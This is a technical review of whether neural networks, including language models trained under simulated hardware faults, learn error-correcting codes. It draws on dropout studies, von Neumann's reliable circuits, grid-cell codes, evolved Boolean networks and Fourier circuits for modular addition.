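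A rough estimate suggests that averaging could produce at most a very slow recovery in η/N. Small disturbances of the logits raise the loss in proportion to their square, so the estimate depends on the variance of the error. In the models that McCourt and colleagues trained, depth grows in step with width, so the number of parameters N grows roughly as the cube of the width w. If all terms agree, the variance falls as 1/w, or N to the power −1/3. The loss from limited size falls at about the same rate, since McCourt and colleagues give an exponent of about 0.3 for clean models under one choice of loss floor. Useful capacity would then hold steady or recover very slowly. With an exponent of 0.75 in the table's sense, the variance falls only as N to the power −1/6, and useful capacity would keep declining.

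So the amount of agreement in ordinary transformers looks too small for averaging to explain the recovery. I would not put much weight on this estimate, though, because it ignores how errors combine across layers. Everett and colleagues also studied models trained with error-free arithmetic, whereas training with faults could make the terms of a dot product agree more. That would be learned robustness without any codewords. Neurons would then increasingly duplicate one another, which might explain why fault-hardened models lose capacity.

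### Assumptions behind the recovery

The second premise depends on comparing two fitted curves, which McCourt and colleagues fit differently. They let the curvature α₂ vary at every positive fault rate but set it to zero for the clean models. Suppose that clean models also improve faster than a power law at large sizes. A straight line fitted to their losses on logarithmic axes would then overestimate the losses at both ends of the size range and underestimate them in the middle. Since η is read off that line, it would be too high at both ends and too low in the middle, which looks like a fall followed by a recovery.

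McCourt and colleagues describe systematic misfits only for the models with faults, so any curvature in the clean ones is probably slight. They reply that the recovery is visible in the raw data, but that check also assumes the clean models' scaling law has no curvature. A fit that lets this curvature vary would settle the question.

The loss floor is less of a worry within the tested range. McCourt and colleagues fixed it at 1.55, the value that best fits the clean models, and report that using 1.85 instead changes little except the exponent α₁. They also found a positive α₂, whereas the likely error would make it negative. If faults raise the floor and the fit ignores this, the losses of fault-hardened models should seem to level off early.

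The extrapolation to unlimited data is harder to defend. The largest model received at most about 19 billion tokens, which is within the range that smaller models cover, since some models with 110 million parameters received 35 billion. But if L_D is smaller in large fault-hardened models than in small ones trained on as many tokens, the correction subtracts too much from the large models' losses and creates some of the recovery. Training a few of the large models for much longer would settle this.

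Tuning could also matter. McCourt and colleagues tried more elaborate ways of choosing learning rates and similar settings, which slightly improved the large models. They went back to a conservative recipe because the better settings caused deviations from the usual scaling laws. They consider the lost performance harmless because they only compare fault rates with one another. That is right if poor tuning hurts clean and fault-hardened models equally. But Everett and colleagues show that, in hidden layers trained with Adam, the largest stable learning rate falls as 1/w when weights and activations are aligned and only as 1/√w when they are not. If faults change the alignment, the same recipe will suit the two kinds of model differently, and the mismatch will grow with width.

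### The weights that never fail

Another complication is that the embedding table and the final matrix run without faults. With a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens, each holds 8,192w weights in a model of width w, for a total of 16,384w, while the number of weights in the rest of the model grows roughly as w³. The fault-free share of the weights is therefore large in small models and shrinks quickly as width increases.

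To see what this alone could do, suppose that at any size, every exposed weight keeps 60% of its value under faults and every protected weight keeps 100%. These percentages are invented, and the example wrongly treats an embedding weight as worth the same as any other.

| Parameters | Approximate width | Share of weights that never fail | Useful capacity in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.9 million | 224 | 46% | 0.79 |
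| 50 million | 512 | 17% | 0.67 |
| 930 million | 1,344 | 2.4% | 0.61 |

Useful capacity falls here even though the network handles faults the same way throughout. So the shrinking share of protected weights could explain at least part of the initial decline in the measured curve. It cannot explain a real recovery, because larger models are always more exposed.

Counting embeddings in N can, however, produce a misleading fit. The decline in the example flattens out, and a parabola through the three values (on logarithmic axes) reaches its minimum near 800 million parameters and then rises. This false rise is negligible up to 930 million parameters, but at 10¹¹ the parabola gives 0.81, whereas the true value in the example is 0.60. A clear rise among the largest trained models would therefore still need another explanation, but the position of the minimum and any extrapolation beyond the data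 are less secure. McCourt and colleagues count embeddings in N throughout, but they have published the loss of every model, so anyone could repeat the fits with embeddings excluded.

### Dropout and copied neurons

The simulated faults are a form of DropConnect, which deletes random weights during training, so earlier work on random deletion is relevant to what the models may have learned. Most of that work is on dropout, which deletes the outputs of random neurons instead, and much of it suggests copying.

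Zhang and Xu (2022), in *Implicit regularization of dropout*, derive the reason for a simple case, with dropout on the last hidden layer and squared error as the loss. Write c_j for what neuron j contributes to the output. On average, dropout at rate p adds to the loss of each training example a penalty of

p / (2(1−p)) × Σ c_j².

If one neuron contributes 1, the sum of squares is 1. If ten neurons contribute 0.1 each, the output is the same but the sum is 0.1. Training penalises this sum, so it favours spreading a contribution over several neurons that do the same job. In a test on 1,000 images of handwritten digits, replacing dropout with this penalty gave about the same accuracy, over 88%, compared with 79% with neither. The study also found that dropout makes the input weights of hidden neurons cluster around a few shared directions, which makes the network equivalent to a narrower one.

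Two other experiments on small networks are consistent with this. *When and where do feed-forward neural networks learn localist representations?* (2018) describes networks trained to sort inputs into ten categories. More dropout tended to produce more neurons that each respond to a single category, and at high dropout rates there were so many of these neurons that several probably represented the same category. In *Synergistic information supports modality integration and flexible learning in neural networks* (2022), dropout significantly increased the redundancy of hidden layers in networks that compute simple logic functions.

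The closest parallel to the scaling curve is an experiment in *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025). It trained small networks with 16 to 128 hidden neurons to tell whether groups of bits contained an odd number of 1s, using dropout rates from 0 to 0.9. A sparse autoencoder then broke the networks' activations down into a larger set of features, with only a few active at once. The experiment calculated the effective number of features from each feature's share of the total activation. Ten features with equal shares count as ten, but the number is lower if a few dominate.

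Dropout reduced the number of features by up to half. The suggested explanation is that each feature has to occupy several neurons to survive, which leaves room for fewer features. Wider networks were less sensitive to dropout than narrow ones, which lost features sharply. This resembles the recovery of η/N, because larger networks give up proportionally less for robustness. Spare capacity seems enough to explain the effect here. The similarity is limited because the experiment counted features instead of comparing losses, and the networks were tiny.

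There is also a case for codes. In *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory* (2024), Marshall and Kirchner treat dropout as channel noise. They compare a layer that gives each feature its own neuron, a layer in superposition, and a redundant code in which each neuron helps to represent several features. Dropout destroys information in the first two, but with the redundant code the network can recover what dropout removes. They argue that error correction lets a network pass the full capacity of a noisy layer through every later layer. This makes codes plausible under dropout, but it doesn't show that training a language model produces them.

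Random deletion during training (dropout) does not always add redundancy either. *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations* (2023) examines how, in many trained networks, a random part of a layer can do nearly as well as the whole layer on a new task. Dropout and DeCov, a penalty on correlated neurons, had almost no effect on this redundancy. Networks apparently acquire it through ordinary training. If language models trained without faults have it too, it does not protect them from faults, so fault training must change something this measure does not capture.

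On balance, the dropout literature makes copying a more plausible alternative to good codes than the argument from the scaling curve implies. But it does not show that copying would need fewer resources as a transformer grows, which is the trend McCourt and colleagues invoke good codes to explain.

### Collapse or saturation

Even a real recovery could reverse in larger models. Everything depends on Δ, the amount by which faults raise the loss floor. In the formula that McCourt and colleagues derive, a gap in the floor multiplies useful capacity by

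(1 + Δ/L_N)^(−1/α₁(0)).

This factor is close to 1 while L_N is large. The table below uses the exponent of 0.30 from the earlier invented example. It assumes that L_N is 0.78, about half the floor, for the largest tested models, and that the clean power law continues to larger sizes.

| Gap in the floor | Capacity lost at 930 million parameters | Capacity lost at 10¹¹ parameters | Capacity lost once L_N is 0.02 |
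|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4% | 16% | 74% |
| 0.05 | 19% | 54% | 98% |

A gap that nobody could detect in the present data might therefore decide whether a commercial-sized model is worth running on faulty hardware.

Once Δ dominates L_N, useful capacity collapses, and every doubling of N halves η/N. In the alternative, saturation, the factor above shrinks just fast enough to keep useful capacity near 1. McCourt and colleagues expect a smooth transition between collapse and saturation as the fault rate changes, and propose defining the threshold at a given scale as the fault rate at the boundary between them. This threshold could move as models grow, so finding one at 10¹¹ parameters would not prove the conjecture, which is about infinitely large models.

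They estimate that a reasonable extension of the experiment would take about 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, which is beyond any university's budget. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, training a model with 10¹¹ parameters on 20 tokens per parameter takes about 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations, so 10²⁶ would be enough to train about 80 such models.

### What the published weights could show

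Examining the insides of the existing models takes far less work, since their weights are public. Until someone identifies a codeword, a distance between codewords or a decoder in one of them, "good code" describes a trend in the losses rather than a known mechanism.

Searching for groups of neurons with nearly the same input weights would test for copying directly. If such groups make up a growing share of the network as p rises, and their size accounts for the lost capacity, a code would explain little that copying does not. Another useful test would be to measure how well the terms of each dot product agree at all sixteen sizes and compare the results with those of clean models.

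Another test would be to track a single error through the network. Averaging limits an error when a layer computes its sum, but does not reduce an error already in the residual stream. A decoder should shrink such an error in later layers while preserving the differences between distinct inputs.

A failed search for a code would be hard to interpret. Marshall and Kirchner show that for some tasks the optimal code almost never has a decoder that runs in polynomial time, which roughly means a practical one. An analyst could easily miss such a code. But a transformer has only a few dozen layers in which to correct its errors, so any code it uses must have a decoder simple enough to fit in them.

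## Why training under noise might produce codes

A decoder inside a transformer would have to run on the same faulty hardware as the rest of the network, so it could make mistakes too. The theory of codes for telephone lines avoids this problem by assuming that the encoder and decoder work perfectly and that noise occurs only between them. A network also has to transform its data at every layer. If each layer decoded its input, computed with the plain values and encoded the result, a fault during the computation could corrupt an unprotected value, and the layer would then encode the wrong result.

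Theorists have shown that networks of faulty parts can nevertheless compute reliably. Whether learning tends to find such networks is less clear.

### Reliable computation from unreliable parts

In 1956, the mathematician John von Neumann showed how to build reliable circuits from unreliable logic gates, each of which computes one bit from one or more others. *Biological error correction codes generate fault-tolerant neural networks* (Zlokapa, Tan and colleagues, 2022) describes a version of his construction in which every gate gives a wrong output with probability p.

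A circuit can guard against faulty gates by running three copies of each gate and having another gate take a majority vote, but the result can never be more reliable than the gate that votes. Von Neumann instead replaced each wire with a bundle of three and used three voters, each of which supplies one wire of the next bundle. A faulty voter spoils only one wire, and the next round of voting can correct the error.

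Suppose that each wire in a bundle is wrong with probability x, independently of the others. After one round of voting, the probability that a given wire is wrong is

p + (1 − 2p)(3x² − 2x³).

If p = 0.01 and x starts at 0.05, x falls to 0.017 after one round and 0.011 after two, then settles near 0.010. Each round still introduces errors, but they don't accumulate. If p = 0.2, repeated voting raises x to 0.5, where the wires carry no information.

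To make errors rarer than p, the construction nests bundles inside bundles. Each gate at one level, including its voters, is built from gates at the level below. Suppose that a gate at each level fails with probability 20 times the square of the failure probability one level down. Starting from p = 0.01, the first three levels fail with probability 0.002, 0.00008 and 0.00000013. If p is above 0.05, each added level makes failure more likely, so 0.05 is the threshold in this example, below which adding levels improves reliability very quickly. In general, the threshold depends on the type of gate and on the wiring, which must keep errors from spreading together through a bundle. For formulas made of two-input NAND gates, which can compute any logical function, the threshold is about 0.09.

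A formula of N gates then needs roughly N × (log(N/ε))^b faulty gates, where b is a constant and ε is the acceptable chance of a wrong final answer. The number of faulty gates needed per original gate grows slowly with N. This standard definition of fault tolerance is therefore weaker than the conjecture of McCourt and colleagues, which requires a fixed share of a language model to remain useful at any size.

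The same scheme works for neurons that sometimes wrongly output zero, a fault that resembles the dropped contributions in the language-model experiment. Zlokapa and colleagues replace the majority vote with a median, computed by four ReLUs that are themselves faulty. Their construction tolerates failure rates up to about 3.7%.

### Noise in real-valued signals

Copying works less well when every neuron's output is slightly off. Averaging M copies of a number reduces random noise only by a factor of √M, so reducing the noise a hundredfold takes ten thousand copies. For bits, by contrast, the chance that the majority is wrong falls exponentially with the number of copies.

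The difference comes from rounding. A voter that rounds 0.9 to 1 removes the noise completely, whereas an average keeps some of it. In a supplementary calculation, Zlokapa and colleagues consider gates that first round each input to −1 or +1. A network of these gates can compute reliably even if each gate adds noise with a standard deviation of up to 0.74. So neurons with real-valued outputs don't need an elaborate code if they represent only two well-separated values. A better code becomes important when a signal has to distinguish many values, and the brain seems to have such a code.

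### Position as a set of phases

Grid cells are neurons in the mammalian cortex that fire when an animal is at places that form a hexagonal lattice. The cells belong to modules with different lattice spacings. Activity in one module reveals where the animal is within a period of the lattice, but not which period it is in. Sreenivasan and Fiete argued in *Grid cells generate an analog error-correcting code for singularly precise neural computation* (2011) that the modules together form an error-correcting code.

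For example, an animal might be on a straight track with 30 positions, numbered 0 to 29, and have four modules with periods of 5, 6, 7 and 11 steps. Each module registers the remainder after dividing the position by its period, so position 17 produces the remainders 2, 5, 3 and 6. Noise might then change the third remainder from 3 to 6.

| Period | Received | Position 17 | Position 27 | Position 6 |
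|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 6 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| 7 | 6 | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| 11 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| Modules that agree | | 3 | 2 | 2 |

No position fits all four modules, so the decoder can detect an error. Position 17 fits three of them and every other position fits at most two, so the decoder can also correct the error. It can correct any error in a single module because any two positions differ in at least three modules. Two positions that agreed in two modules would be at least 5 × 6 = 30 steps apart, which is longer than the track.

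Two modules would be enough to tell 30 positions apart, and the other two provide redundancy. All four could label 5 × 6 × 7 × 11 = 2,310 positions. Each further module multiplies this number, so the animal's range can grow exponentially with the number of modules while a fixed fraction of the code remains available for correcting errors. Adding copies of one module would not extend the range.

Real neurons are noisy in every module at once. A phase is the remainder divided by the period, so position 17 has the phases 0.40, 0.83, 0.43 and 0.55. Suppose that noise turns them into 0.45, 0.78, 0.48 and 0.50. The decoder gives each candidate position x a score,

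Σ cos[2π(x/λ_j − φ_j)],

where λ_j is the period of module j and φ_j the phase received from it. A perfect match scores 4. Position 17 scores 3.80, and the runner-up, position 18, scores 2.27.

For the same reason, the faulty chip in the language-model experiment checks its arithmetic with remainders. Networks that learn modular addition also represent numbers as phases at several periods.

### A neural network that computes inside the grid code

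The phase code is useful for computation as well as storage because a network can add encoded numbers without decoding them. Adding two numbers adds their phases, ignoring whole turns. In the example above, 8 has the remainders 3, 2, 1 and 8. Doubling each remainder and dropping whole turns gives 1, 4, 2 and 5, which are the remainders of 16.

Zlokapa and colleagues use this to build what they call a logical neuron out of many noisy ones:

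1. The network multiplies the encoded inputs by whole-number weights and adds them, phase by phase.
2. A decoder has one neuron for every value that the sum could take. Each of these neurons computes the score of its value from sines and cosines of the phases, and a step function switches on only the neuron with a high score.
3. An encoder turns the winning value back into phases. It can use the phases of some function of that value, so that it finishes the computation while it restores the code.

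For example, the phases of 0 can stand for "false" and those of 8 for "true", so the sum of two inputs is 0, 8 or 16. To compute AND, the encoder maps 16 to the phases of 8 and the other two sums to the phases of 0. To compute XOR, which is true if exactly one input is true, it maps 8 to the phases of 8 and the other two sums to the phases of 0.

Noise also affects the encoder and decoder. The construction still works because the score of the right value grows in proportion to the number of modules M, while the random variation in the scores grows only as √M. The chance of picking a wrong value therefore falls exponentially with M. The main theorem assumes independent Gaussian noise on each neuron's output, independent failures of synapses (the connections between neurons) and a fixed limit on the number of synapses per neuron. If the noise and the failure rate are both below thresholds,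 a network can simulate a formula of N gates with an error probability of at most ε, using on the order of N log(N/ε) faulty neurons. The grid code cannot reliably correct failed synapses, so the construction wraps it in a repetition-based code like von Neumann's.

The overhead per gate is again not constant. At ε = 0.01, it rises by a little over a third from a million gates to a billion. The grid code can achieve a better rate, but here each logical neuron distinguishes the same few values no matter how many modules protect it, so the rate falls as M grows. McCourt and colleagues describe the construction as not necessarily efficient.

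Sums with many inputs cause a larger problem. The required number of modules is proportional to e^(aσ²), where σ is the size of the noise. Zlokapa and colleagues describe a as a constant, but their formula for it includes the number of inputs and the size of the weights, because the noise from all the inputs adds up in each phase. With σ = 0.1, three possible values and weights of ±1, e^(aσ²) is about 3 for two inputs and about 4,000 for twenty. The dot products in a transformer have hundreds of terms, so a network of this kind would have to split each one into many small steps, with a decoder after each step.

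In simulations of a NAND gate, ten modules with 3,000 copies of each tolerated noise with a standard deviation of about 1.4 and a synaptic failure rate of about 70%. Both exceed the researchers' estimates for real neurons, which are 0.5 and 50%. But without the copies, the ten modules would tolerate little noise compared with biological levels, so the result depends heavily on repetition. The researchers say that only experiments could show whether the brain performs fault-tolerant computation.

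The theorem shows that fault-tolerant neural networks exist. But Zlokapa and colleagues chose the weights by hand, and nothing in the proof suggests that training would produce those weights.

### Evolving codes in small networks

In *Noisy dynamical systems evolve error correcting codes and modularity*, McCourt, Fiete and Chuang (2023) give some evidence that an undirected search can find codes. They evolved Boolean networks, in which every node is either 0 or 1. At each time step, a lookup table determines a node's next value from the values of a few other nodes. Most of the networks had eight nodes, and each node depended on at most three others for the AND task and four for the XOR task.

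Each network started with two input bits in two of its nodes and 0 in the rest. It then ran for several steps, and after each one, noise flipped each node with a probability of about 1%. After a final step without noise, the researchers read the answer from one node. They varied the number of steps slightly, so a network had to hold its answer stable rather than reach it only briefly. Fitness depended only on how often the answer was right.

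The researchers started with random networks and evolved them by changing their tables and connections at random and keeping the fitter variants. Combining pairs of networks as well made little difference. They ran 150 populations and reported all of them. In over 80%, the final network gave wrong answers less often than noise flipped a single node, and the median error rate was nearly ten times lower than the noise rate. Each run examined about 10⁸ of some 10⁴⁰ possible networks, so it was very unlikely to find such solutions by luck.

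The evolved networks settle into one pattern across all eight nodes when the answer is 0 and another when it is 1. In the typical AND network, these patterns differ in every node, and in the XOR networks they usually differ in seven of the eight. After noise flips a node, the network returns to its pattern within a step or two. This is much more direct evidence than a scaling curve, because the codewords, the distance between them and the decoding step are all visible.

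However, the code is a repetition code. If two codewords differ in all eight positions, relabelling 0 and 1 in some nodes turns them into 00000000 and 11111111. Repetition is the best code for a one-bit answer, so these tasks could not show whether evolution would produce a better code than copying where one exists.

Tasks with several outputs are more informative. When two AND gates shared an input, evolution produced a separate group of nodes for each output, each with its own maximum-distance code. McCourt and colleagues point out that this scheme has a constant rate, because the number of message bits grows in proportion to the number of nodes. But if the groups stay the same size, so does the minimum distance. The relative distance then falls toward zero as groups are added, so the code is not "good" in the coding-theory sense. In a task with three possible answers, the network instead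 spread three codewords over all its nodes. This is closer to a genuine code, but it is a single small example.

### Does error correction make learning easier?

McCourt and colleagues explain why codes are so common in these experiments with a principle they call error-correction-enhanced evolvability. Noise first favours networks with a weak code. The code also protects them against mutations, since a changed table entry has much the same effect as a node that sometimes flips. A protected network can therefore accumulate mutations without losing its function and reach improvements that are several mutations away, including better codes.

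To test this, they mutated evolved AND networks and called a mutation lethal if, even without noise, the network could no longer compute AND. Most mutations were lethal in networks without error correction, but only a small percentage were lethal in networks with it. Error-correcting networks survived three mutations in a row about as often as the others survived one. As the populations evolved, the share of lethal mutations fell along with the error rate.

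These measurements show that the protection exists, but not that it speeds up adaptation. It could also slow adaptation, because selection has fewer differences to act on when most mutations have no effect. A direct test would evolve networks that start with and without a code on the same new task and compare how quickly they improve.

McCourt and colleagues later applied this principle to language models, treating learning and evolution as the same kind of adaptive process. But unlike mutation and selection, gradient descent, the usual way to train neural networks, computes which small change to each weight would reduce the loss, and a bad step is rarely fatal. Protection against sudden damage is therefore less useful in training than in evolution. Fault-hardened language models also needed more training data than ordinary ones, so any benefit from such protection did not outweigh the added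 difficulty of learning under faults.

### A preference for error correction without any noise

Bayesian learning assigns a probability to every possible model and updates it with each observation. The essay *Simple versus Short* argues that such learning can favour programs that correct their own errors as they run, even on perfect hardware, and not just the shortest program that fits the data.

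The argument uses singular learning theory, a branch of statistics developed by Sumio Watanabe. When there are many observations n, the theory scores a region of models by approximately

nL + λ log n,

where L is the average loss of the best model in the region and λ is its learning coefficient. Lower scores mean higher probability. If two regions fit equally well, the one with the smaller λ wins. Roughly speaking, λ is small if many nearby models are almost as good.

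The models in the essay are programs for a Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer. Each program symbol has some probability w of being misread, independently each time the machine reads it. The data come from a program without misreadings, so the best value of w is 0. How quickly the loss rises as w increases from 0 depends on how the program uses the symbol. If one misreading makes the answer wrong, the probability of a wrong answer is proportional to w. If the program still answers correctly after any single misreading, a wrong answer takes two misreadings, and its probability is proportional to w². The loss grows as the square of this probability, provided the observed outputs contain a little noise.

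| Misreadings the program survives | Loss near w = 0 | Contribution to λ | Range of w that 10,000 observations barely rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | w² | 1/2 | 0 to 0.01 |
| 1 | w⁴ | 1/4 | 0 to 0.10 |
| 2 | w⁶ | 1/6 | 0 to 0.22 |

The last column leaves out constant factors, so a symbol that the program protects against one misreading counts half as much as an unprotected one. According to the essay, a program can get this protection by running several times and taking a majority vote, which takes longer.

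The voting instructions also take up symbols, and these are unprotected. Suppose that a program of 100 symbols has λ = 50, and that voting halves this to 25 but requires v more symbols, each of which adds 1/2 to λ. The longer program has the lower λ if v is below 50. So in this setting, error correction is preferred only when the corrector is small compared with what it protects.

Murfet and Troiani (2025) give the formal version in *Programs as Singularities*. If a program gives the right answer despite any C misreadings drawn from a chosen set of d possible errors, then λ for that set is at most d/(2(C + 1)). They have to restrict the set because an error in the last step can change the answer with no time left to correct it. They leave open the problem of errors in the correcting mechanism itself.

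Their worked example also shows how broadly they define correction. It is a small machine that checks whether a string contains the letter A, run for two steps on six short strings. Of 30 possible errors in its program, 24 are harmless on their own, which lowers the bound for those 24 from 12 to 6. They are harmless because the machine never reads the faulty entry on these inputs or because what it writes no longer matters, not because any step repairs the error. A low learning coefficient is therefore not by itself evidence of a decoder.

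The argument needs several more steps before it applies to transformers. *Simple versus Short* states that nobody knows whether neural network training favors run-time error correction, or how such training relates to Bayesian learning. The formula also holds only for large n, and Murfet and Troiani expect that terms it omits may matter for programs.

Another difference is that the Turing machine's reading errors are independent, so repeating the computation gives a new chance of getting it right. A slightly wrong weight in a transformer is wrong in the same way each time the model uses it, so three runs with the same weights would repeat the same mistake. A transformer could correct the error by majority vote only if it had learned the same function in several separate sets of weights.

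The fault-blind language models are evidence against a strong preference of this kind, because any error correction in them would have had to come from the learning process itself. In the Bayesian argument, the advantage of error-correcting programs grows with the data, but these models became more fragile with more data.

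## Circular codes in networks that learn addition

Some networks learn to represent numbers as phases. The best-studied examples are small networks that learn addition modulo M, where the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by M. For M = 13, 7 + 9 gives 3. Researchers usually train these networks without adding noise, so any protection against noise would be a side effect of learning the task.

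### Adding numbers as angles

Neel Nanda and colleagues took apart single-layer transformers in 2023 and worked out how they add numbers modulo M, as *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) recounts. The embedding places the numbers at equal intervals around a circle, and the rest of the network adds the angles of the two inputs. The network uses three to eight circles at once, each with its own frequency f. Going from one number to the next turns the angle by f/M of a full turn.

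For M = 13, adding 1 moves a number 27.7° around the circle with frequency 1. The number 7 lies at 193.8° and 9 at 249.2°. Their angles add up to 443.1°, which is a full turn plus 83.1°, the angle of 3. On the circle with frequency 5, adding 1 moves a number 138.5°, so the order around the circle begins 0, 8, 3, 11, 6, 1. Adding the angles of 7 and 9 on this circle also gives the angle of 3, which is now 55.4°.

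Networks add the angles in more than one way. In the "Clock" method, they multiply coordinates, using cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β. In the "Pizza" method, which another group found later, they average the two points. The midpoint lies at half the summed angle or directly opposite, and its distance from the centre is |cos(πf(a − b)/M)|. This distance is close to zero when the two inputs are on nearly opposite sides of the circle. If M = 13 and the inputs differ by 6, the distance is 0.12 at frequency 1 but 0.57 at frequency 5, so the frequency-5 circle can supply the answer when the frequency-1 circle gives almost no signal.

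The network then has to turn the angles back into a number. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers*, give the rule for a prime M. On any one circle, the right answer is the number c for which

cos(2πf(a + b − c)/M)

is largest. In an idealised network, the logit for c is the sum of these cosines over all circles, as in the grid-cell decoder. Dividing it by the number of circles gives a score, which is always 1 for the right answer.

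### What a second circle adds

With M = 13, the scores depend only on how far an answer is from the right one.

| Answer is off by | Frequency 1 | Frequency 5 | Average of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.885 | −0.749 | 0.068 |
| 2 | 0.568 | 0.121 | 0.344 |
| 3 | 0.121 | 0.568 | 0.344 |
| 4 | −0.355 | −0.971 | −0.663 |
| 5 | −0.749 | 0.885 | 0.068 |
| 6 | −0.971 | −0.355 | −0.663 |

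With frequency 1 alone, the best wrong answer scores 0.885. Adding frequency 5 lowers that score to 0.344, because numbers that are neighbours on one circle are far apart on the other. Adding a second copy of frequency 1 instead would leave the score at 0.885.

This makes the circles a code in the geometric sense. The codeword for a number is the list of its coordinates on all the circles, scaled to length 1. The inner product of two codewords is then exactly the average cosine in the table, so

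squared distance = 2 × (1 − score).

The closest codewords are 0.48 apart with frequency 1 alone and 1.15 apart with both frequencies. The margin, which is the gap between the correct answer's logit and the highest wrong logit, measures the smallest distance in the code.

Scaling every codeword to length 1 slightly understates the benefit of repetition, because a second copy strengthens the signal. If each circle instead keeps a radius of 1, the closest codewords are 0.68 apart with two copies of frequency 1 and 1.62 apart with frequencies 1 and 5. Both arrangements use four dimensions.

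Suppose noise turns the result of 7 + 9 by 20° on the first circle, from 83.1° to 103.1°. That is closer to 4 than to 3, so a network with only this circle would answer 4 instead of 3. If the circle with frequency 5 is undisturbed, 3 still scores 0.97, and the best wrong answer, 6, scores 0.51. An undisturbed copy of the frequency 1 circle would also give the right answer, but by a much smaller margin, with 0.97 for 3 and 0.94 for 4.

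Because 13 is prime, each of the 13 numbers has a different position on every circle. Without noise, one circle would therefore be enough, and the others are redundant. There are only six different frequencies, since frequency 7 is the same as frequency 6 in reverse. With all six, every wrong answer scores −0.083, and every pair of codewords is the same distance apart. This is the largest minimum distance possible for 13 vectors of equal length, but achieving it takes twelve dimensions.

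Li and colleagues proved that certain networks with one hidden layer, and a polynomial in place of the ReLU, must use every frequency to get the largest possible margin for a given size of weights. They trained a network with 2,944 hidden neurons to add four numbers modulo 47. Each neuron ended up with a single frequency, and the neurons were spread almost evenly over all the frequencies. They also observed similar waves in the attention matrices of one-layer transformers but did not prove that these must appear.

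### How many circles networks learn

McCracken and colleagues trained both transformers and feed-forward networks without attention. Feed-forward networks with one hidden layer and no embedding learn nearly all of the roughly M/2 frequencies. Adding an embedding or a second hidden layer reduces this to a handful, and the researchers do not know why. They found that the number of frequencies in these smaller sets grows roughly as the logarithm of M, in feed-forward networks with M up to 4,999 and in Clock and Pizza transformers with M up to 4,013.

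Their theorem explains why so few can be enough. Suppose that a network picks m frequencies at random. With probability at least ρ, every wrong logit is more than δm below the right one if

m > [2 ln M − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)] / [ln(π/δ) − 1].

For δ = 0.156 and ρ = 1/2, this simplifies to m > ln M, or about 4.5 frequencies when M is near 90. The proof replaces each cosine with a parabola, which overstates the gap, so the constants are too favorable. A stricter bound on the cosine changes the constants, but the bound on m remains logarithmic in M.

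The theorem describes something close to a good code, though McCracken and colleagues do not put it this way. A number below M carries log₂ M bits, and m circles take up 2m dimensions. If m grows as ln M, the network stores about 0.72 bits per dimension however large M gets, and the relative gap δ stays fixed. Copies of a single circle cannot do this, because the gap between neighbours on a circle shrinks roughly as 1/M², and keeping the same margin would take about M² copies.

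However, the theorem is about random frequencies, and the experiments mainly counted how many frequencies the networks learned. These results don't establish whether the smallest distance in trained networks also stays large as M grows. The decoder also needs more computation as M grows, since it has to compute a score for every possible answer.

Some evidence suggests that training favours frequencies that work well together. Across 100,000 feed-forward networks trained with M = 91, those that had learned frequency 2 were less likely to have learned 1 or 4. McCracken and colleagues attribute this to related frequencies raising the logits of wrong answers. Similarly, in the smaller example with M = 13, the highest-scoring wrong answer scores 0.727 with frequencies 1 and 2, but 0.344 with frequencies 1 and 5. This pattern is better evidence for a code than the number of frequencies, because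 it concerns the distance between codewords.

### An approximate Chinese remainder theorem

The researchers describe what all these networks do as an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. The exact theorem, which also underlies the grid-cell example, is that remainders for divisors with no common factor determine any number below the divisors' product.

Networks do something similar even when M is prime and so has no useful divisors. Each neuron responds to a group of numbers that lie close together on its circle. With M = 13, 3 and its neighbors form the group 2, 3, 4 on the circle with frequency 1 and the group 8, 3, 11 on the circle with frequency 5, so the two groups share only the number 3.

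The redundancy that allows error correction comes from having more circles than are needed to tell the numbers apart, like the extra modules in the grid-cell code. The theorem itself doesn't correct errors.

### Do deeper networks correct errors by repeating themselves?

An appendix to the same paper, headed "Deep networks learn error correcting codes", reports that deeper networks use fewer frequencies yet reach a lower loss and larger margins. It proposes that this happens because later layers repeat the first layer's computation and add their results to the same logits. McCracken and colleagues conjecture that the probability of a wrong answer could then fall from around M^(−k) with one layer to around M^(−kL) with L layers, for some constant k.

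The evidence for repetition comes from two-layer transformers. Many neurons in the second layer follow simple waves in a and b, like those in the first, although the share depends strongly on the training settings. The main experiment on depth and frequency count used feed-forward networks. The appendix text does not specify which type of network produced the loss and margin curves.

A larger margin need not mean a better code. With M = 13, frequencies 1 and 5, and the sum of the two cosines as the logit, the right answer gets a probability of 35%. If a second layer adds the same logits again, the probability rises to 72% and the loss falls sharply. But this only lowers the temperature of the prediction, as doubling the final weights would, because the relative sizes of the logits stay the same. To tell a better code from larger logits, researchers would have to divide the margin by the overall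 size of the logits.

Repetition across layers can still help if the layers make independent errors, because adding their results would average out some of the noise. That makes it at most a repetition code. It cannot fix an error in the embedding, because every layer would start from the same wrong position. The several frequencies within a layer more closely resemble a code, and deeper networks use fewer of them.

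McCracken and colleagues tested one feed-forward network, with M = 91, by adding noise to its weights. They multiplied each weight of the neurons that share a frequency by a random factor, typically between 0.8 and 1.25, and the loss hardly changed. But each frequency can have many neurons, fourteen in one of their examples, so averaging within a frequency could explain this. Comparing networks with the same number of neurons but different numbers of frequencies would show whether spreading the neurons over more circles adds protection.

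### Number helices in language models

Large language models also place numbers on circles, although they learn from ordinary text. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied how three models with six to eight billion parameters add two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% of the sums right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama 3.1-8B 98.0%.

In all three models, a straight line and circles with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100 together give a good description of the activation for a number. The numbers 7, 17 and 27, for example, have the same position on the circle with period 10. The researchers call the combination a helix because the position moves along the line as it goes round the circles.

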